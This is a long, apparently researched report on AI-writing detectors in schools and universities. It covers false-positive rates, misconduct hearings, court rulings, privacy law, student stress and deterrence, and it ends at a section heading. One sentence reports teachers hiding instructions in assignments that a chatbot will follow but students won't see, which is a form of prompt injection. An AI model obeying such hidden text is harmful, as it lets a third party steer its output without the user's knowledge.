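Jabarian and Imas found that GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of the human texts at every threshold they tried from 0.1 to 0.9. It met a 1 per cent cap on false flags, but could meet a 0.5 per cent cap only by flagging nothing. Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01 per cent, but their 1,992 human passages are too few to test it, because one mistake would already be 0.05 per cent. A school would need about 30,000 human texts without a false flag to be reasonably confident that a detector met that cap.

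The right cap on a detector's false-positive rate (the share of human-written texts it flags) depends on what the school wants to guarantee. Suppose the school wants 95 per cent of flags to be right, and the detector misses 10 per cent of AI texts. The cap can then be about 1.2 per cent if 20 per cent of texts are AI-written, but it has to be about 0.1 per cent if only 2 per cent are. If the school wants an honest student to have less than a 1 per cent chance of a false flag over 40 essays, it needs a cap of about 0.025 per cent, assuming the detector's mistakes are independent. The false-positive rate can also be much higher for some groups of students than the average, so the school should check separately that it stays under the cap for groups such as second-language writers.

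Vendors often set the threshold, but a school that can't change it can still use its own cap to decide whether to buy the product.

Jabarian and Imas hope that a strict cap on how much human writing is wrongly flagged would also spare students who use AI only for light help, such as grammar correction. This seems optimistic for heavier help. Pangram's results on the older abstracts that Karr and colleagues tested show that a detector can meet a very strict cap and still flag most AI-edited text.

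### What a correct flag leaves open

Even a correct flag shows only that a model produced or revised the wording. Schnell separates several claims that people often treat as one: the text resembles AI writing, a model produced it, a particular student used the model, and that use broke the rules. The positive predictive value measures only how likely the second claim is, given the first. The last two need evidence from outside the text, such as what the assignment allowed.

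*When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (Jessica Hullman, 2026) uses conference papers to show how even an accurate detector can flag many acceptable texts. In the example, 40 per cent of authors write their own papers, 40 per cent let AI do most of the thinking and writing, and 20 per cent have their own ideas but use AI for all the wording. A near-perfect detector flags the last two groups. If the organisers object only to authors who let AI do most of the thinking, a third of the flagged papers are acceptable.

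Whether to reject a flagged paper then depends on how bad each kind of error is. If rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as letting an unacceptable one through, the organisers should reject a flagged paper only when the chance that it is unacceptable exceeds two-thirds. In Hullman's example, the chance is about two-thirds. If the share of authors who use AI only for wording rises from 20 to 25 per cent, and the share who write their own papers falls by the same amount, the chance drops to 62 per cent and a flag alone is no longer enough to justify rejection.

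Among the 10,000 essays, with a base rate of 20 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, 96 per cent of flags correctly identify AI writing. If a third of the correctly flagged students had used AI in a way their teacher allowed, only 64 per cent of all flags would point to a broken rule. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* argues that a detector score can't establish misconduct even on the balance of probabilities. The arithmetic doesn't support that as a general rule about AI authorship, since many flags are far more likely than not to be right. Misconduct is harder to establish because a correctly flagged student may have used AI with permission.

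The gap is smallest when the rules are simple, as on the master's programme that banned generative AI outright. Hullman also treats teaching as a special case, because students learn to think partly by finding the words themselves. But a teacher who allows chatbots for grammar but not for drafting needs to know what the student asked the chatbot to do, and a more accurate detector wouldn't reveal that.

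## What happens to a student who is accused?

A flag has no consequences until a teacher acts on it. The teacher can talk to the student, lower the mark, or refer the case to the institution, which may hold a hearing and impose a penalty. The institution is supposed to prove that the student broke the rules, but students have often had to prove that they wrote their own work. Courts and ombudsmen have generally overturned findings because the procedure was unfair, and have said much less about whether detectors are accurate.

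### Talking, marking down or referring

John Grady, a literature teacher at a high school near Cleveland, Ohio, puts every student essay through GPTZero. If the score is above 50 per cent, he checks the document's revision history. If the history shows few edits and hardly any writing time, he asks the student to explain. Students who admit using AI rewrite the essay for less credit. Grady described this routine in NPR's December 2025 report *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI*.

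In September 2025, Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old in Prince George's County, Maryland, received a screenshot from her teacher in which a detector gave a 30.76 per cent probability that she had used AI for a piece about the music she listens to. She denied it in a message on the school's online platform and asked the teacher to try a different detector. The teacher did not respond and lowered her grade. When her mother met the teacher in mid-November, the teacher said they had never seen the message, and after the meeting no longer believed that Ostovitz had used AI.

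Taken at face value, that score meant Ostovitz was more than twice as likely as an AI to have written the piece. Edward Tian, GPTZero's co-founder, told NPR that a score under 50 per cent from the tool suggests a human author. The teacher seems to have taken any substantial percentage as evidence of AI use.

A lowered mark can be harder to challenge than a formal charge. Schools often give wide freedom to teachers who take no formal action against a student, according to Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026), so the student may get no hearing. A formal referral brings more safeguards but can take months. Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, describes a nursing student at Australian Catholic University who waited six months for the university to clear her. Meanwhile her transcript showed "results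 withheld", which she believes is partly why she missed out on a graduate job.

### The hearing

Students in England and Wales who have exhausted their university's procedures can complain to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator. Its *Casework note* sets out what it expects of a university that suspects AI misconduct. The university should tell the student in writing what it suspects they did and why, and share all the evidence, including any detector report. It may hold a viva, an oral examination on the content of the work, but should allow for the time that has passed since the student wrote it. It should also let the student explain how they worked, and consider whether a disability or a second language has made their writing look suspicious. It should give reasons for its decision and explain why a lesser penalty would not be enough.

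In July 2025 the ombudsman published six case summaries, five of them about students whom universities had accused. One of the five was autistic. The university's detector had flagged one of this student's earlier essays, but the university had accepted that the student wrote it without AI. When it accused the student over another essay, the student supplied their planning and notes but said anxiety, depression and a recent bereavement would keep them from attending the panel. The panel compared the essay with the student's other work, found misconduct and gave a mark of zero.

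The ombudsman upheld the student's complaint, according to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator's *AI and academic misconduct*. It accepted that the panel had examined the essay itself and not relied only on the software. But the panel had not properly considered the student's notes, and the university had withheld some of the evidence, so the student had no fair chance to comment on the comparison with their other essays. The university reconsidered the case and cleared the student for a second time.

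Two international students complained to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator about how their universities had handled their vivas. In one case, the university shared none of its evidence before the viva, and the examiners asked about the subject but not about how the student had done the assignment. The Office upheld that complaint in full. In the other, a panel recorded that the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the transcript showed only that the student had looked up synonyms on Google. The Office recommended that the university reconsider, but it judged a separate finding of collusion reasonable because someone else had given the student more help than the proofreading rules allowed.

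A fourth student submitted an essay with references that did not exist. Chatbots often invent sources, so this is better evidence of AI use than a detector score. But the student said they had recorded the references wrongly, and produced the correct sources along with earlier versions of the essay. The university failed the student without explaining why it found this unconvincing. It offered to reconsider after the Office of the Independent Adjudicator raised concerns about its reasoning.

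In the fifth case, a student told the examiners during a viva on their dissertation that they had used AI to help write it. They had not declared this on the submission form, although the university required it and had told them about the rules, including in an earlier misconduct case. The panel gave a mark of zero. The student complained that they had received no credit for honesty, but the Office of the Independent Adjudicator rejected the complaint, finding the process fair and the penalty proportionate. The sixth complaint, from an MBA student who had run a marker's feedback through a detector, also failed.

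In its rulings against universities, the ombudsman objected mainly to withheld evidence, thin reasoning and a misreported interview, which would have been unfair even if the detector had been right every time. It also criticised one university for not considering whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. Aformeziem, in *Catching the wrong students*, goes further than the ombudsman did and treats the rulings as the predictable result of using unreliable detectors on second-language writers. The ombudsman published these cases for their lessons, so they can't show how often hearings go wrong.

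### Who has to prove what

The usual standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, which American universities call a preponderance of the evidence. The university has to show that misconduct is more likely than not. The ombudsman says students do not have to disprove it.

Universities can shift the burden of proof to the student without changing their rules. The panel in the first viva case decided against the student partly because the student "had not shown" that they had written the work themselves. Australian Catholic University asked students for handwritten notes, typed notes and internet search histories to rule out AI use, according to emails that Bergin describes. The university says it no longer does this. One paramedic student sent dozens of pages of evidence and asked to see more of the university's evidence. The university sent back the student's own essay, which was a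 copy of the Turnitin report without the highlighting.

*The Algorithm on Trial*, an investigation by the University of Melbourne student magazine Farrago, describes a hearing that lasted about five minutes. The only question was whether the student could think of a reason why their writing "might have come up as AI generated". Students can explain how they wrote an essay, but they can't know why a company's software gave it a particular score. The university made the allegation four months after the student submitted the essay, and dropped the case the week after the hearing.

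Drafts and notes can clear a student. An American law school dismissed a case against a student who had documented eight weeks of work on a legal brief, according to ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*. But *Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is unfair to penalise students for lacking records that nobody had told them to keep.

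Bassett and colleagues also make the much stronger claim that no combination of detector scores, stylistic signs, differences from earlier work, similarity to a chatbot's answer, confessions under pressure and missing drafts can meet the standard of proof by making misconduct more likely than not. Their best argument is that these pieces of evidence are not independent. A marker who has seen a detector's flag starts looking for formulaic phrases and neat punctuation, finds them because ordinary academic writing is full of them, and counts them as confirmation.

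This is a good reason to give a detector's flag less weight, but not to ignore it. In a worked example by Bassett and colleagues, a detector's flags are right 91 per cent of the time when a tenth of papers are AI-written, although a university can't know that share. The University at Buffalo takes a middle position. It told the ABA Journal that its standard requires instructors to have evidence of unauthorised use beyond the flag. Bassett and colleagues would treat invented references as misconduct in their own right, which is neater because nobody has to decide whether a chatbot wrote them.

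### Appeals and the courts

The most detailed public record of a disputed flag is the ruling by Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*. Orion Newby, who is autistic, was in his first term at Adelphi University in New York State when he submitted a history essay in November 2024. A tutor from the university's support programme had helped him with it. Turnitin scored the essay as 100 per cent AI-generated. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it zero, met him and filed a misconduct report that recommended a three-hour course. Newby denied using AI. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which put the chance of AI writing at zero, and he sent in the results.

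On 3 December the academic integrity officer told Newby that he was responsible and had to attend a plagiarism workshop. Oelze emailed Newby the next day to say he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, but it seemed that "their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". Newby appealed on 5 December, and the same officer rejected the appeal two days later.

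In January 2026 Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. She held that Oelze's email had undermined the accusation. Adelphi had also broken its own rules by not giving Newby the adviser he was entitled to under its code, ignoring his detector results, and letting one person decide both the case and the appeal. She did not rule on whether Newby had used AI or whether Turnitin is accurate. The two detector results of "human" were weak evidence because detectors can miss AI text, but the university still had to consider them.

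Plagiarism Today points out that Adelphi had better ways to investigate, such as interviewing the tutors and examining the files. It suggests that the university may not have done so because it considered the matter nondisciplinary. That label was misleading, since a second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion, according to Newsday. Newby's mother told the newspaper that the family had spent a six-figure sum on legal costs, and Marber did not grant Newby's request for tuition and costs, so few students could afford to win this way. The ruling has limited force as a precedent because it comes from a trial-level court.

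Five days later, another court upheld the expulsion of Haishan Yang, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota. He had taken an eight-hour qualifying exam in August 2024 under instructions that banned AI tools. According to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), the examiners thought his answers were unlike his earlier writing and contained ideas that the course had not covered. They also compared his answers with ChatGPT's. The Minnesota Court of Appeals found substantial evidence for the university's decision, according to Brown's *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (2026).

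The examiners had relied on comparisons of the kind that Bassett and colleagues reject, not on a detector. Yang's case differed more from Newby's in its procedure. Steptoe's *AI And Plagiarism In Higher Education* (2026), a law firm's guide for universities, notes that a federal court had already dismissed Yang's claim against university officials. He had received detailed notice of the allegations, had an advocate, presented his evidence and could appeal. Judges in such cases mostly review how a university reached its decision, so Yang's defeat and Newby's victory don't prove whether either of them used ChatGPT.

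American schools also have considerable freedom to punish AI use. In November 2024, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Levenson, 2024) left in place the penalties that Hingham High School in Massachusetts had given a pupil over his use of AI in a history project. He had received a Saturday detention and zero for two of the project's six sections, and his course grade had fallen from B to C+, according to The Decoder's *US court ruling backs school's right to penalize students for AI cheating*. The ruling was preliminary and decided only whether the court should step in before a full hearing.

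### How many accusations succeed

Few institutions publish outcomes, and some could not easily do so. For example, the University of East Anglia does not routinely record AI cases separately from other misconduct, according to *Academic misconduct and misuse of artificial intelligence*, its reply to an information request.

Imperial College London's *Academic misconduct cases involving the use of AI* lists 14 cases for 2024/25. The college found 12 of them proven and two not proven. Five of the 12 students received zero for a module but could resubmit for credit, three lost a whole year's marks and had to retake the assessments, and one was expelled. The other three received a reprimand or had to resubmit an assessment for a capped mark. Fourteen is a small number for a large university, so these are probably the cases that staff thought most serious or best supported. The high proportion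 proven is therefore weak evidence of how often flags in general are correct.

Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, Davis (2026), a vice-provost, told instructors that the software had probably flagged almost 1,485 human-written pieces of work as AI-generated in autumn 2024. Davis based this estimate on an assumed false positive rate of 1 per cent, as Vanderbilt did, and did not count actual false flags.

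His more useful figure is that a third of AI cases before the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible", because the accuser had submitted a detector result without other evidence. The boards decided only that the evidence was too weak, not that the students were innocent. Instructors kept bringing cases that rested on a detector alone even though the university had already banned them.

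At Australian Catholic University, internal documents recorded nearly 6,000 referrals in 2024, about 90 per cent of them related to AI, according to Bergin. The university called those figures "substantially overstated" and said that it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals and that about half of confirmed breaches involved AI. These figures are hard to reconcile. By the internal count, only about 600 referrals did not concern AI, so if half of confirmed breaches involved AI, there could have been only about 1,200 confirmed breaches. Adding about 1,500 dismissals would still leave more than half of the referrals unexplained. Either the internal figures are wrong, as the university says, or many cases ended in some other way.

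The university also said that it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's score was the only evidence. Emails and documents that Bergin obtained indicate that the university regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone. Both accounts could be partly true if staff opened cases because of a score and dropped them months later. The University of Melbourne's student union told Farrago that many allegations there in 2023 also rested solely on Turnitin's score, although the union thinks training and policy changes in 2025 have helped. A tutor at Melbourne said one reason for relying on the software is that markers are paid for 30 minutes per essay, while a proper investigation takes about two hours.

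This is fairly good evidence that staff defer to scores when they decide whom to accuse, but weaker evidence that panels defer to them when they decide who is guilty, since Washington State's boards dismissed such cases. An experiment could settle this by giving panels the same case file with and without a score, but the evidence so far consists of documents and testimony.

### Using a flag only to start a conversation

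Many defenders of detectors accept that a score should never decide a case. Broward County's school district in Florida, which is paying Turnitin more than $550,000 over three years, told NPR that it uses the tool for "conversation and feedback, not grading". Steptoe advises universities to treat a flag as a lead to follow up with the student. When Washington State cancelled its contract, some of its staff objected that flags had usefully prompted them to compare a submission with the student's earlier work. They complained in WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* that the university had cancelled the software because of a practice it already prohibited.

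A conversation can also settle whether the student broke a rule. University of Technology Sydney's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) points out that a high score could reflect AI use that the student disclosed.

Bassett and colleagues reply that the conversation is biased before it starts, because the teacher already suspects the student and controls the mark. An honest student may confess to end the matter. They argue that a confession given under that pressure doesn't show that the flag was right. Grady estimates that "if it was AI", the student admits it about 75 per cent of the time. We can't tell from this how often honest students confess, because the estimate leaves them out and he has no independent way of knowing who they are. His penalty is also mild, which makes it easier for students to confess whether or not they used AI.

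Still, an admission that explains which chatbot the student used and what they asked it is much better evidence than a bare "yes, I did," because it gives the teacher something to check.

Bassett and colleagues accept asking students to talk about their work as part of an assessment, but argue that a student under investigation should have a right to silence. A chat prompted by a flag doesn't fit clearly into either category, because the student may not know that it could lead to a charge. Teachers could reduce the problem by telling the student this at the start, asking about the work before mentioning the score, and not changing the mark until they have heard the answer. In Ostovitz's case, a meeting changed the teacher's mind, but it took place about two months after the accusation.

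### Uploading students' work

A teacher who runs an essay through a detector may also break privacy rules. In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally stops schools that receive federal education funds from disclosing identifiable student records without consent. An exception for contractors that work for the school under its direct control can cover a detector the school has licensed, but a free website a teacher has found has no agreement with the school. Davis warned Washington State's instructors that uploading work to outside detectors could breach FERPA and students' intellectual property rights. Northern Illinois University adds that biased detectors could create problems under discrimination law.

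In the European Union and the UK, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any essay that can be linked to a student. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that a candidate's written exam answers are personal data. A university therefore needs a lawful basis for checking essays, a contract with any company that processes them on its behalf, and safeguards if the data goes to a country without equivalent protection. The EU regulation also restricts the use of software to make decisions with serious effects without real human involvement, so a university that automatically gave zero to every flagged essay could be breaking the law.

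Removing the student's name lowers the risk but may not eliminate it, because essays often contain personal details. Bassett and colleagues note that many detector companies don't say how long they keep submitted work or whether students can have it deleted, and that some store it on servers overseas. They recommend that institutions use only services they have a formal contract with. Some teachers also paste essays into a chatbot and ask whether it wrote them, which carries the same risks, and chatbots can't reliably recognise their own writing.

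## How does suspicion change students and their teachers?

Few students face a misconduct panel, but many more worry about one. Surveys and interviews link that worry to stress, duller or rougher writing, silence about AI use, and worse relations between students and teachers. Students also say that the risk of an accusation makes them use AI less, which is what defenders of detectors hope for. Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported. No published study seems to have compared classes that use a detector with similar classes that don't, so nobody knows how much detectors contribute to any of these effects.

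### Stress

The most quoted figure comes from Studiosity's *Student Wellbeing* (2026), for which the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,373 students at UK universities in October and November 2025. Of those who used AI for their studies, 75 per cent felt some stress about a detector wrongly flagging their work: 37 per cent were slightly stressed, 23 per cent moderately, 10 per cent very and 5 per cent extremely. Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026) called this "significant stress", although about half of the stressed students were only slightly stressed. It would be fairer to say that about one AI user in seven was very or extremely stressed.

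Studiosity sells writing feedback to universities and now offers students a way to "self-validate" their work, so it stands to gain from worry about detectors. It also wrote the survey questions, with advice from YouGov. One question asked students for the three most stressful things about using AI, and the most common answer, given by 52 per cent, was being falsely accused of cheating. Students could give that answer even if they felt little stress, so the figure doesn't measure how worried they were.

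The worry is real. Students also raised it unprompted in the comments that Stephenson and Armstrong collected, including some who didn't use AI for their assignments. Any flag on these students' assignments would be wrong, but the 75 per cent figure leaves out those who don't use AI at all.

Some groups of students worry more than others about false accusations. In the YouGov survey, 81 per cent of international students who used AI felt some stress about being wrongly flagged, compared with 74 per cent of domestic students. False accusation was among the top three stresses for 66 per cent of humanities and social science students but only 49 per cent of those in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Essays are a bigger part of a humanities degree, which may fully explain the gap. Occasional AI users were also more likely than regular users to worry about an accusation, according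 to Times Higher Education. Regular users may have got used to the risk, or worried students may use AI less.

Gaba and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education*, looked for the same worry among younger students. They collected 3,789 Reddit posts from 2023 and 2024 and used GPT-4 to label whether each post discussed detectors and whether it expressed negative emotion. About 77 per cent of the posts about detectors expressed negative emotion, compared with 63 per cent of the others. The gap was 19 percentage points in student forums and 10 points in the teachers' forum.

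Gaba and De Cristofaro conclude that detectors create "measurable emotional harm" and that students bear more of it. Their data can't support a conclusion that strong. People tend to post about a detector when it has caused them trouble, so those posts would be gloomier than average even if most students never thought about detectors. Only 204 of the posts came from student forums, and only about 65 of those mentioned detectors. With so few posts, the difference between 19 and 10 points could easily be due to chance.

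They also argue that detectors cause fear among students whom nobody has accused, and cite two posts. In one, a student whose teachers had brought up detectors feared a year of "awful grades" from false results. The other is a poor example, because the student who wrote it had already received a 96 per cent score from Turnitin and feared another. The YouGov figures are better evidence that the fear spreads beyond the accused, because 75 per cent of AI users is far more than the share who can have faced an accusation.

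### Writing for the detector

TechSpot's *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans* reports that a checker on a school-issued laptop scored a pupil's essay about a Kurt Vonnegut story as 18 per cent AI-written. Turnitin would have hidden a score that low, but this pupil saw it and replaced "devoid" with "without", and the score dropped to zero. Swapping one word does no harm, but a pupil who concludes that uncommon words are dangerous has learned a bad lesson about writing.

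University students describe similar habits. One told Stephenson and Armstrong about "the anxiety of avoiding certain words in essays" in case they looked like AI writing. Studiosity quotes another who reported avoiding "certain phrases, words and persuasive techniques". That student was answering the worldwide version of the YouGov survey, which covered 10,330 students in nine countries.

Stefanus Galang Ardana and Merry Christiana (2026) studied six students in Indonesia who were writing theses in English as a second language, and found what they call "authorial alienation". The students moved away from their own way of writing to avoid looking suspicious, according to *AI detectors can turn academic integrity into a student trust problem* (2026), a summary by Student Voice AI, a company that sells analysis of student comments. They began to do this as soon as they believed a detector might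 misread them, even if no one had accused them. Six interviews can show how this happens but not how often. Second-language writers are a sensible group to study first, since some detectors have flagged them more often than other writers, and students who are unsure of their English will find it hard to judge whether an odd score reflects a real fault.

Other students pay to see their AI-detection score before they submit an essay. Moorhouse and Jia (2026), who both teach English at a university in Hong Kong, describe this trade in *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy*. For a few dollars, sellers on shopping sites will run an essay through the same detector that the student's university uses. The student reads the report, edits the essay, and may pay for several more checks until the score looks safe. Some sellers raise their prices when final essays are due.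 Sellers usually promise that the detector company won't keep a copy of the essay, but they can't guarantee it. Customers have complained that the company did keep a copy, and that they were accused of plagiarism when the essay they submitted matched it.

Moorhouse and Jia worry most about how this affects revision. Students told them that they now revise mainly to lower the AI score, when they should be reconsidering the argument and tightening the evidence. On social media, students share prompts for making a paragraph less "AI-like", for instance by adding grammatical mistakes. Moorhouse and Jia infer from the number of sellers and from conversations that paid checking is becoming common, but they haven't measured how common it is, and nobody else seems to have either.

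Checking essays in advance also makes the detector less useful. Moorhouse and Jia observed some students celebrating low scores on work they had used AI for. If both these students and honest ones keep editing until the score drops, the teacher can learn little from a low score at submission about who wrote the essay. Honest students who trusted the system and didn't check are then most at risk of being wrongly flagged. Making the prose rougher may not even help, because detectors respond differently to edits.

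Fear of detectors can lead students to start using AI. In *AI Detection Pushed My Students to Use AI*, Maye (2026) describes a student who started using generative AI only after hearing a rumour that em dashes set off detectors. Maye teaches writing and is reporting what students said, which is evidence that this can happen. It would take a survey to find out whether detectors prompt more students to start using AI than they deter.

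### Telling the teacher about AI use

Many universities now ask students to declare how they used AI. This is cheaper than detection and more informative, since students know what they asked the chatbot to do, but it works only if they are willing to disclose it. One student in the YouGov survey wrote about being encouraged to disclose AI use: "this feels like a trap to me".

Du and He (2026), in *Examining EAP Students' AI Disclosure Intention*, tried to measure what makes students willing to disclose their use of AI. They surveyed 324 students on compulsory academic English courses at an English-language university in China, then interviewed 15 of them. The questionnaire measured students' intention to disclose AI use, their belief that they could admit it without unfair judgement or punishment (psychological safety), and their fear that others would think badly of them (fear of negative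 evaluation).

The results are standardised coefficients, which give the expected change in one measure, in standard deviations, when another rises by one standard deviation. The intention to disclose AI use rose with psychological safety (0.42) and fell with fear of negative evaluation (−0.29). That fear rose with the beliefs that disclosure would have bad consequences (0.37), that the rules were unclear (0.33), and that teachers were likely to detect or question AI use (0.18).

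Multiplying the coefficients along the chain gives a rough estimate of how much detection matters. A student who is one standard deviation more convinced that teachers would notice AI use would be about 0.05 standard deviations (0.18 × 0.29) less willing to disclose it. The same calculation gives about 0.10 for unclear rules and 0.11 for expected consequences. On these figures, a university that wants students to declare AI use honestly would gain more from clear rules and mild consequences than from switching off its detector.

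That conclusion depends heavily on how Du and He built their model. In it, expecting to be caught can affect disclosure only by making students afraid, but a student who expects the teacher to find out anyway might decide to disclose. All the answers also came from one questionnaire at one university, so they can't establish cause and effect. A student who likes their teacher may answer every question favorably. Du and He also measured what students intended to do and didn't check whether they did it.

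The interviews make the numbers more believable. One student thought a teacher who read a declaration might "check my work more carefully". Another expected the teacher to conclude that "I cannot write well by myself", a worry unrelated to rules or detectors. Students who were willing to disclose often mentioned a teacher who had said plainly that AI could help with ideas or grammar. They also said teachers varied a lot, so a student might declare AI use in one course and hide the same use in another.

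### Trust between students and teachers

Unclear rules damage trust even when no detector is involved. HKU Common Core's *False Positives and Real Anxiety* summarises a 2025 study for which Jack Tsao interviewed 58 students and 12 teachers. Vague university guidelines had left teachers to make up their own rules. One class banned Grammarly, while in another AI-written essays went undetected. Some students reported being penalised for work they had written entirely themselves. A student who loses marks for using a spelling tool, then sees a classmate's chatbot-written essay go unpunished, has good reason to think the system is arbitrary.

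Detectors can make this worse when a teacher trusts the score over the student. In one Reddit post that Gaba and De Cristofaro quote, a student showed a teacher a document's version history, and the teacher still didn't believe them. Ardana and Christiana accuse lecturers who rely too much on detectors of "pedagogical abdication", which means letting software make a judgement that they should make by talking to the student. The accusation is plausible, but it rests on the accounts of six students.

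*Mapping Instructors' Attitudes Towards Cheating with AI* (2026) analyses instructors' online posts about AI cheating. Repeated encounters with AI-generated work had left the instructors frustrated and weakened their sense of connection and purpose. Some used detectors or locked-down browsers as deterrents. Others talked to students about responsible use, or tried to scare them by explaining that teachers can hide instructions in an assignment that students won't notice but a chatbot will follow. People who post about cheating are presumably angrier about it than most of their colleagues, so the analysis can't show how typical these feelings are.

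In these posts, the damage comes from the AI-written work itself. One instructor wrote that "the cheating jumps off the page even without the detector". That teacher would still suspect students if the university cancelled its detection software, and might be wrong more often, since the admissions officers who judged essays by eye did only moderately well. Switching off a detector removes one source of false accusations, but it doesn't restore a teacher's confidence that the student wrote the essay.

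Belcher (2025), in *10 Ways AI Is Ruining Your Students' Writing*, says that many humanities professors, especially those with heavy teaching loads, are giving up on assigning papers because they find the struggle against AI writing exhausting. Belcher, who teaches literature, thinks this is a mistake because students who don't learn to write don't learn to think. Belcher gives no numbers, but if many professors are doing this, it may be the most serious effect in this section, because even students who would have written the essays themselves lose the practice.

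Moorhouse and Jia blame the loss of trust on students, who declare their AI use inconsistently, and on teachers, whose policies are ambiguous. The researchers want universities to explain what they use detectors for and what a score can't show, so that students worry only about having AI generate text and not about using it to edit their language. This would help only if detectors could distinguish edited text from generated text, and current products often can't.

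### Does the risk of an accusation deter students?

According to Bassett and colleagues, institutions often justify detectors as a deterrent. A detector could deter cheating even if it made many mistakes, as long as students believed it worked. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 42 per cent of students said the possibility of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI for their studies, the most common reason given.

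Fear of an accusation must mostly affect how students use AI, because 94 per cent of them had used it for assessed work. At least 36 per cent of students both feared an accusation and had used AI, even if all the non-users also feared one. Fear may have led them to ask a chatbot to explain a concept and then write the essay themselves, as a teacher would want, but it may equally have put some of them off uses their teacher allowed. The survey covered AI use in general, so its results can't distinguish between these effects.

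The fear seems to be fading. It put off 53 per cent of students a year earlier, and the share who had pasted AI text directly into an assignment has since risen. But the share put off by false or invented answers fell even more, from 51 to 35 per cent, and the share put off by their institution's bans or discouragement fell from 31 to 21 per cent. Students may just be more comfortable with AI in general, at universities that object to it less, rather than less deterred by this fear in particular.

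Many students say they would follow rules against using AI. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reports a survey of more than 6,000 UK students by Edinburgh Napier University. Of those who used AI in their studies, 67 per cent said they would not use it for an assessment if told not to. About 5 per cent of habitual users admitted to using it always or most of the time when they knew it was forbidden. In the YouGov survey, 21 per cent agreed that they would use AI to write their papers if there were no rules, and 62 per cent disagreed. Students have an obvious reason to make themselves look good, but if their answers are roughly honest, a rule alone deters many of them, and a detector should be judged by how much it adds to that deterrence.

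The strongest argument for some kind of checking comes from students who do their own work. Some resent classmates who use AI. Of the students Stephenson and Armstrong surveyed, 19 per cent said that unfairness to students who don't use AI made them less likely to use it. In the YouGov survey, 35 per cent put other students' use of AI to get better grades among their three main stresses, compared with 52 per cent who chose being falsely accused. Some students support detectors outright, according to the University of the Philippines' *Study examines student perspectives on AI detection tools* (2026).

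Unchecked use of AI can also lead students to use it when they would rather not. A creative arts student told YouGov that everyone else on the course used AI and that "I would be at a disadvantage if I didn't use it". Wonkhe (2026), a British higher education site, found that 62 per cent of students who were not eligible for means-tested funding thought that not using AI did or would put them at a competitive disadvantage. Among eligible students, who generally come from poorer households, the figure was 45 per cent, and these students were 9 percentage points less likely to use AI on assessed work. If AI raises marks and nobody checks for it, students who hold back lose out, and poorer students seem more likely to hold back.

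### Experiments on warnings and markers

*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) comes closest to testing whether detectors deter people from using AI, though its experiment was very small. Twenty-one people wrote short opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot available. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their submission, and nine did not. The warned writers spent about two minutes longer on each piece and exchanged slightly more messages with the chatbot. Several gave up on the chatbot and wrote the pieces themselves, which Tabach says no unwarned writer did.

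Most people in both groups pasted in what the chatbot had written. On a scale where 1 means an exact copy of a chatbot message, the median score was 0.95 with the warning and 0.98 without. Tabach showed 251 judges pairs of texts, one from each group, and asked which one a human had written. They picked the warned writer's text in 54 per cent of 1,999 comparisons. Tabach calls this statistically significant, but the calculation treats every comparison as independent, although the judges were rereading the same 41 texts. One warned writer who never used the chatbot also accounts for much of the effect. Without that writer, the figure is 52 per cent, which is just short of significance even if the comparisons are treated as independent.

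The notice also mentioned no penalty, so the writers had nothing to lose. A student with a degree at stake might react much more strongly. Tabach cites two older studies of plagiarism software in real courses, where students did have something to lose. Among medical students, plagiarism fell from 21 to 2 per cent over successive year groups after the software arrived together with penalties. At the University of Botswana, it fell from 20.5 to 16.2 per cent when students knew about Turnitin. Software can therefore deter plagiarism, and penalties may account for much of the difference between the two results. But while students can avoid a plagiarism match by not copying, they can still get an AI flag after they stop using AI, or they can keep using it and edit the text until the score drops.

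*When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), an economics experiment, found that people used ChatGPT less when a human assessed their work. If the same is true of students, teachers deter some AI use by visibly reading every essay, even without a detector, and may lose some of that effect if they leave the judging to software.

None of these experiments compared real classes with and without an AI detector, so a university can't tell from them whether switching its detector off would make students calmer or lead them to use AI more. Students might fear their teachers' hunches just as much, and the rules, the teachers and the students' own scruples may be what limits AI use, rather than the detector.

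Some universities could now provide the comparison. The University of Waterloo in Canada stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in September 2025, and Curtin University in Australia did the same in January 2026, according to Aformeziem. Researchers could survey students on the same courses before and after such a change, and check whether the gap between coursework marks and supervised exam marks widened. They would also need to study similar universities that kept their detectors, because chatbots and the rules about them were changing at the same time.

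## Do recorded drafts, proctoring and device monitoring work better?

A record of how a student wrote an essay is usually better evidence than a detector's score, because the teacher and the student can go through it together. These records show pasted text clearly, retyped text less reliably, and little about ordinary help from a chatbot. Remote proctoring and device monitoring collect far more information about the student, and both can flag innocent behaviour.

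### Signs of composing and copying

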